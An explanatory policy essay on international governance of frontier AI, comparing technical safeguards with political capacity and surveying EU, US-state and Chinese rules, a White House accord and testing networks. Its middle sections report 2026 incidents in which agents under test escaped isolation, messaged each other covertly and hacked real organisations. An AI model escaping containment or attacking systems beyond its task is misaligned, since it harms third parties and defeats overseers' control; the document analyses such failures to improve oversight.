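# Technical and Political Guardrails for Frontier AI: What International Risk Management Would Need Beyond National Regulation

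## Technical safety measures and political capacity: the basic distinction

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) does not tie the term to a fixed model size or computing budget, because the frontier moves as the technology does. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and several firms in China. The dangers that worry these companies and their governments include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human intervention) acting outside their operators' control.

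Most rules for frontier AI companies are national or, in Europe, regional, but the effects of their models cross borders. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents and possibly a new international institution, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States and China did not sign. People who debate what governments should add to national rules often conflate what engineers can do to AI systems with what governments can do together, and the two need separate treatment.

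A technical safety measure is anything a person does to an AI system or its surroundings to make harm less likely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts these measures by the level at which they work. At the data level, a developer can remove dangerous material before training. At the model level, it can train the model to refuse certain requests. System-level measures surround the finished model and include input and output filters, a sealed test environment, and a monitor that stops a run. Ecosystem-level measures lie outside any one product, where the engineering begins to depend on other people's cooperation.

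Political capacity is a government's ability to take part in negotiations, make commitments, and get its agencies and companies to do what it agreed to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes one lack of this capacity, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both Washington and Beijing, the people who know how to test frontier models are often not the people with the power to make decisions.

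Political will is a government's wish to reach an agreement, as distinct from its means to do so, and a government can have either without the other. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) treats will as scarce, suggesting that rapid progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis. A former OECD official makes a similar point in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, recalling how fast states set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. If will is the main obstacle, a shock might be enough to produce an agreement. But if Asia Society is right about the capacity gap, governments made willing by a shock still could not negotiate competently over a model's test results.

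### Two uses of the word "guardrail"

Writers on AI use "guardrail" for both technical safety measures and political capacity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) uses it for two kinds of software. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that it had put additional guardrails on its computing clusters after an intrusion in July 2026. It also used the word for the filters on commercial AI models, which had blocked its own investigators because the filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The investigators switched to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

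The "global guardrails" in Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) are promises between states, not technical controls that engineers can install. The paper recommends that Britain use its presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to secure them, which requires the support of the United States and China. These guardrails work only if officials in several capitals can make such promises and keep them.

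The same distinction applies to "pacing", a word much in use since the summer of 2026. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), pacing within a company means a series of decisions that put safety before speed, while pacing across the whole field requires coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify. A company can begin pacing its own work immediately, but it cannot begin field-wide pacing alone.

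Verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised, is both technical and political. It uses technical tools, such as methods of checking what a data centre is doing, to support a political bargain. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) explains that restraint is rational for each side only when it has enough confidence that the other side is constrained too. Better tools can supply that confidence, but they cannot settle what counts as a breach or what should follow one.

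### The stages of risk management

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. They adapt these from ISO 31000, an international standard used by organisations of all kinds. Planning sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification is the search for sources of risk and for events that could follow from them. Analysis estimates how likely and severe those events are. Risk evaluation compares the estimates with the criteria and leads to a decision. Mitigation then reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

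The word "evaluation" has two meanings here. In AI work, it means a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which belongs to the analysis stage. "Risk evaluation", the fourth stage, means deciding whether to accept the risk found in the analysis.

| Stage | What a developer can do | What one government can do | What needs agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set capability thresholds: levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards | Require thresholds by law | Common thresholds |
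| Identification | Search its own test records for misbehaviour | Collect incident reports from companies under its jurisdiction | Warnings across borders, and a shared idea of what deserves one |
| Analysis | Test its models | Test models in a public institute; demand documents | Test methods whose results other countries accept |
| Risk evaluation | Release, delay or stop a model | Allow or restrict a model in its own market | Consultation when a model anywhere crosses a threshold |
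| Mitigation | Contain, monitor and secure its models | Enforce safeguards; prepare public services for failures | Joint response; coordinated pacing, with verification |

Developers' safety policies already include many technical measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include deployment safeguards, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that hold a model's trained parameters. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

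The companies describe their thresholds in similar terms but define them differently. In the versions METR compared, Meta counts a threat only if its model would "uniquely enable" it, while OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice in biology against the tools available in 2021. On a plain reading, a model that only matched a rival's dangerous abilities could stay below Meta's threshold but cross OpenAI's. Governments that want a threshold to mean the same thing in two countries would first have to settle these differences in wording.

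The last column is deliberately short because international cooperation is demanding. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* offers four considerations that favour it. Harm that crosses borders is a reason for warnings, and the possibility that companies could move to wherever rules are loosest is a reason for common thresholds. Some states cannot test models themselves, and incompatible rules make every check more expensive; both considerations are relevant to shared testing. An issue that raises none of the four can be handled nationally.

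Of the items in that column, warnings have the weakest national basis. A government can pass on few warnings if it does not hear about failures at home. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rated the preparedness of 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The containment incidents of summer 2026

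In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got round the isolation, exchanged information through an unauthorised channel, and searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for solutions to their test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

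Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, closed it off and informed law enforcement. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face's announcement and notified the company, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part. Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI, according to a source in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI said the account contained inaccuracies but did not identify any.

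The disclosure prompted a rival, Anthropic, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The models did not need to escape the test environment, because a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests, had left internet access open, although the instructions told the models there was none. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

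Meta announced a similar break-in on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces it to the same supplier, and a spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that Google had known since July of three intrusions by its Gemini model but said nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google said it had not spoken up because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time when it found that the target was real.

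The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, also had an incident after deliberately giving agents internet access for a cyber test. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the incident was contained within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, and AISI later notified GitHub, the American platform involved, and other affected parties.

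### Which failures needed better containment, and which needed contact

In the table's terms, the OpenAI case begins with a fault in planning. OpenAI had strong safeguards for models in public use but did not extend them to all of its internal tests. AISI admits to a related lapse. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Both organizations had set the acceptable level of risk for a weaker or more closely guarded system than the one they were testing.

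At the identification stage, OpenAI noticed a warning sign but lost track of it. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what had been happening, and testing resumed. This failure does not fit easily into either the technical or the political category. A better sandbox would not have fixed the communication between teams, and no diplomats were involved.

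Engineering would have helped most at the mitigation stage. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because it comes from the company at fault and concerns a system tuned with hindsight, but the case for monitoring hardly depends on the exact figure. The Anthropic and Meta cases called for an even simpler measure, checking that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to do this before every evaluation and to watch runs as they happen.

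Other failures would have remained. From 13 to 19 July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face was over, OpenAI's agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own networks. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue said afterwards that his company had suspected a frontier laboratory, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. If there had been an agreed way to ask the few companies capable of building such an agent, OpenAI might have looked at its logs some days sooner. Anthropic's victims had not noticed the breach, so they could not repair it until they were told. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had published, which makes Google's silence more serious than its harmless outcome suggests.

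Contact also has limits, because a duty to notify is only as useful as the monitoring that detects the problem. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, proposes a common definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. If the 72 hours start when a company discovers the problem, the rule would have changed nothing in this case, since OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after its own alert. The delay was in discovering the problem.

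Almost none of this required governments to deal with one another. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so the FBI could take a complaint from one about the other. In a less famous but stronger cross-border case, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over a German wiki for software developers between 11 May and 2 July and used it as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) credits four outside researchers with documenting it; they counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The company was American and the website German, but OpenAI's report could go to a regulator in Brussels that serves 27 countries. If the wiki had been in a country without such a regulator, or the agents had come from a country where reporting was not customary, it is hard to say who would have contacted whom. An intrusion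 like the one at Hugging Face could also look like an attack by a foreign state if it came from an unknown operator abroad.

### Law, treaty and voluntary commitment

Even within single jurisdictions, it was disputed who legally had to be told. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official testified in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it "far from clear" who had to be told.

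European officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission before going public about the hacks, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later demanded more information. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports doubt about whether the EU's AI Act applies. The Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but a Commission official argued that it can apply once a model breaks out and affects the European market. Like OpenAI's safeguards, the Act is thus stronger for released models than for those still being tested.

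The commitments in these disputes differ in who can enforce them. A state, or the EU for its members, can impose binding law on companies in its jurisdiction. The AI Act is one example, and the EU's AI Office has had powers to enforce it against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A treaty binds states to one another under international law. No police force enforces it, and a government that signs usually has to pass its own laws before the treaty applies to companies.

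A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce. Both states and companies make them. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* cites the eleven norms for behaviour in cyberspace that a UN expert group produced in 2015, which remain non-binding. It also describes an autumn 2026 accord in which American AI companies promised the White House internal monitoring and outside audits. President Trump called the pledges "morally binding". Voluntary commitments can later become law. The safety policies that METR compared began as voluntary documents, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it.

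## The case for national rules and voluntary pledges

The United States government opposes any international authority over AI. On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that no "global regulator" would secure a prosperous future. He said Americans would make their own laws and other countries should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. President Trump was blunter at the November summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen. He opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain the technology and promised not to let it happen, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management.

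Kratsios supports international dialogue as long as it does not turn into governance, and Washington has itself proposed that it and Beijing notify each other of certain AI-related security incidents, according to The Indian Express. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The containment failures of summer 2026 did not change that position.

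Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also relies on law at home, but she does so because she wants more regulation. In August 2026 she called loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks, as Cakirtekin reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). She pointed to the AI Act, which obliges providers to keep assessing risks and to maintain safeguards. She argued that Europe helps to set the standard for others because foreign companies take its rules into account. She also called for international cooperation, so she agrees with Kratsios at most partly. In her view, the AI Act lets Europe act against rogue systems now, regardless of what other governments agree to later.

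### Why authority might belong at home

The first argument for national rules is jurisdiction. Frontier developers have offices, staff and data centres in particular countries, and only officials of those countries can search them or summon their executives. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). An international body has such powers only if governments grant them. Treaties also usually apply to companies through national law, so anyone who wants international rules has reason to want good national ones first.

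This argument shows that national law is necessary, which few people deny, but it leaves open whether national law is enough. The officials with power over a developer answer to their own citizens, and the people its models harm may live in other countries.

National law should also be easier to correct than a treaty, which normally changes only when its parties consent. The EU, for example, amended its AI Act in a little over eight months. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*), and they entered into force on 27 July 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). They postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate sexually explicit images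 of people without their consent from 2 December 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The example fits poorly with the view it is meant to support, because the EU is 27 states legislating together, while the United States, a single nation, has been unable to pass a federal law on frontier AI. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's proposals and that consensus was elusive. The speed of correction seems to depend less on the number of countries involved than on whether they have a working legislature.

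Kratsios also argued in New Delhi in February that policy focused on speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have been a foundation for abundance but was abandoned. He would rather update existing rules sector by sector and use by use, with medical regulators, for instance, handling medical AI. Trump adds that global rules would make America lose its lead over China in a race it has to win.

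The worry about incumbents has some merit. Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that big firms may invoke safety to lobby for rules that work as a "moat". But the same objection applies to regulation at any level, and to informal arrangements. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to clarify how it would treat frontier models. It kept the resulting rulebook private, which made smaller laboratories unhappy, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

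Regulation by sector and use would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had no customer and belonged to no sector.

### What the existing rules require

The EU AI Act has the widest reach of the binding rules. It applies to general-purpose models. The European Commission uses two signs to identify them, training that took more than 10^23 computing operations and the ability to generate language or to generate images or video from text. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

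Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that arises from the most powerful capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, offensive hacking, and help with biological and chemical weapons among its examples. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires the provider to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it.

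These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. According to the European Commission, the office can now demand information and access to a model, and can require its provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

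The Act largely exempts tests before release. *Article 55* also asks providers to deal with systemic risks "at Union level", and on that wording a provider need not assess harm that would fall entirely on people in, say, Kenya or Brazil. The AI Office may also lack enough staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate in a report and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

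In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires safety policies and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's fine for a first violation is capped at $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not start until 2028.

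Kratsios told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would legislate on their behalf. But Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that members of Congress have tried to override the state rules. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, was circulating in June 2026, when OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law. If Congress overrode the state rules without replacing them, the country with most of the leading developers would regulate frontier AI mainly through general laws on fraud, hacking and liability.

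China's binding rules apply to the services companies offer. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that provides generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. It must then govern content, protect users and label what its models generate. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing right to monitor a model during training.

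A different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from a national cybersecurity standards committee, covers the frontier dangers, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but companies are not legally required to follow this guidance.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from | What it leaves out |
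|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that put such models on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; for systemic risk also testing, mitigation, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Most testing before release; harm wholly outside the EU |
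| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety policy; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Independent audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety policy; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Independent audits |
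| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus an annual independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Any audit before 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing in some cases; training-data rules; content controls and labelling | August 2023 | Models with no public service; continuing outside access during training |
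| China's Framework 3.0 | Nobody is legally bound | Advice to check safety during training and guard against escape and deception | No legal date | Enforceable duties |

A large developer selling in Europe and the United States will therefore face several reporting deadlines for the same accident, but it can satisfy them all by meeting the shortest. How the law defines a reportable incident matters more, because the deadlines do not apply to incidents outside the definition. A Californian official thought the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside it.

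### The White House accord

The administration's main alternative to new law is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. He signed the accord with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

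The companies committed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor independently assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the team and the auditor and makes sure that the company acts on them.

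These steps might well have helped if OpenAI had followed them in the spring. Someone assigned to check the monitoring could have noticed that it did not cover the tests in which the agents escaped. The accord also came quickly, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. And the approach has a sound rationale. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that because developers know more about their systems than regulators do, a duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them may stay useful longer than a detailed technical specification.

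The same article notes that the accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It doesn't specify auditor qualifications or test methods, or require companies to publish results. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, keep the report to itself and announce that it passed. According to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had promised independent evaluation before, so the third layer was not new for them. It was a bigger step for the administration, whose former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

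Some deadlines followed on 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the signatories. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Although the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, the dates give outsiders something to check.

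No formal mechanism enforces the accord, but existing law might partly enforce it. The FTC investigation covers potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised an audit but never held one could be charged with deception. A company that hired a lenient auditor would be much harder to catch, because the accord does not define a proper audit. The task force, whose vice-chairs include Ferguson, is also considering how liability law applies to AI companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it is due to report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February.

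Private lawsuits are another route. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion in which the claimants accuse OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its tests, whether or not it signed a pledge. But damages come after the harm, and a court in San Francisco is of limited use to a victim who cannot easily sue there.

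The surest way to enforce the accord would be to turn it into law, which its text allows for: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Illinois has already done so for audits. Supporters of voluntary pledges can fairly call them a trial run for legislation, but that defence weakens the longer the government that arranged the pledges opposes such legislation.

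### Whether market access reaches models built abroad

Defenders of national rules argue that a government can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell in its market, even though it has no authority over their laboratories abroad. The AI Act works this way. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can then send its demands to that representative and back them with a fine based on the provider's worldwide turnover.

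So far the reply holds up fairly well. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about twenty. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. A foreign company also cannot opt out by declining to cooperate. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, but the code is only one way of showing compliance, and the Act binds Meta regardless. China's Interim Measures likewise apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

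The leverage a country gets from market access depends on the size of its market. A developer will put up with a good deal of trouble to keep its customers in 27 European countries, but it might leave a small country that asked for the same documents. Kratsios's advice that every nation should legislate for its own people is therefore much more useful to some nations than to others. Market access also gives governments little control over a model that is not yet on sale. The OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki, for example, affected Europe before any product launch.

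Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because a developer can publish a model's parameters without selling anything. The EU's AI Act addresses this, at least on paper. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, unless they have systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider with duties of their own, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

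Suppose a Chinese company posts the weights of a dangerous model and the Commission orders a recall. The company can take down its own page, and download sites may cooperate, but neither can delete the copies on other people's machines. A fine will worry the company only if it has business or assets in Europe. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so that person probably wouldn't count as a provider under the one-third test.

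The rules are still of some use at this point. Most people will use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, and regulators can find that company. A developer that hopes to sell to Europeans later also has a reason to test before it publishes. But neither of these restrains a criminal who runs a private copy. Blocking all downloads would hurt defenders who depend on open-weight models, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

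Defenders of national rules can correctly point out that an international agency could not recall the copies either. The only dependable time to act is before publication, when the developer's home government is the one with power over it. Zhao doubts that merely releasing weights clearly counts as providing a service to the public, so China's binding rules may not apply. A European regulator who wanted the model tested before anyone could download it would have to persuade Beijing to require the test.

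## The case for linking scientific panels, testing institutes and existing forums

To make that request, the European regulator would need a forum that includes Chinese officials. Several exist, with different members and functions, and some people think governments should improve and connect them instead of building one authority for AI. Such an arrangement is called a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single body in charge. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the parts of the regime complex for climate policy, including a UN convention, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, several funds, and coalitions of cities and of financial firms.

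In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution had faded less than a year later because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated for one body.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared other international regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body carries more political weight and avoids duplicated effort, but tends to be slow and hard to reform, and struggles to combine strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because governments would be stuck with it. They advised watching whether the scattered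 institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate.

### Why one body might not do

Different AI problems need different participants. Almost every country has an interest in how its hospitals and schools get access to AI, so a UN body suits this subject. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes a few institutes with expert staff and secure computers, and sharing the details widely would be dangerous. A promise to shut down a runaway agent will achieve little unless the company running the agent makes it too. A single organisation could cover all these problems only by splitting into committees with different members, which would recreate many of the coordination problems it was supposed to solve.

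Separate bodies can also keep one dispute from blocking all other work. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Goldberg that AI safety met a fair amount of resistance in those talks. Some developing countries suspected that safety was a pretext for keeping the technology from them, as they also suspect of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments should discuss safety. Other parts of the UN had worked on AI separately since 2013, with uneven results. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons recently suffered a setback.

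Modest bodies can start at once, whereas governments may take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. GCSP argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, but build up from narrow, practical steps, as they did in nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Some convergence has already happened this way, without a treaty. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and the draft Great American AI Act all single out the most powerful systems at roughly 10^26 training operations. Civil aviation, another of GCSP's examples, fits this pattern less well, because governments wrote a broad convention and created a permanent organisation for it in 1944, well before most people had flown.

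### Shared science

Climate policy has had a shared scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988. Volunteer scientists review published work for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The procedure is tedious, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it in later negotiations. It is also slow. The IPCC completed its sixth assessment in 2023, nine years after its fifth.

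In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. Like the IPCC, the panel reviews existing research, but it reports every year and does not need governments to approve the text. The Assembly asked the panel to inform policy but not prescribe it.

This design gives up some political ownership in exchange for speed. That is probably the right trade for AI, since a nine-year-old assessment of language models would have little practical use. But governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved, and the United States objected to the panel before it had produced any. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

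In a November 2026 letter, Britain's AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Officials elsewhere might reasonably wonder how far a British government body reflects British interests, but they would have less reason to if a panel of forty scientists from around the world reached the same view.

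The comparison with climate fails in one respect, because climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, while private companies build most advanced AI systems and, as Carnegie Endowment points out, share too little information about them. A panel that reviews published research will therefore learn about an unreleased model only what its developer chooses to publish. For example, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in May 2026, but outside scientists could not have read about it until July.

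The panel also has a competitor in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the state of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-eight countries commissioned it at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This kind of duplication does little harm. Two groups of scientists who reach the same conclusion are more convincing than one, provided they are not largely the same people. If they disagree, governments learn that the question is open.

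### Shared testing

Testing institutes can examine models more closely than a panel can. Several governments have set them up since 2023, and they soon began to cooperate. Britain and Canada linked theirs, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* described this as part of a growing network. The United States then promoted a formal network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but its work is still much the same. It looks for testing methods that institutes in other countries can trust.

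The network's third joint exercise tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cyberattacks. The participants took tasks from public benchmarks and ran them on open-weight and closed models. They were more interested in the problems of running such tests than in the models' scores.

An agent's score depends on choices the testers make, such as how many attempts the agent gets, which tools it may use, and whether a person or another model marks the result. If testers in London allow ten attempts and testers in Tokyo allow one, they may report quite different levels of danger for the same system. In February 2026 the network published its members' points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. A small country can rely on Singapore's result, and avoid the cost of repeating the test, only if it knows how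 Singapore ran it.

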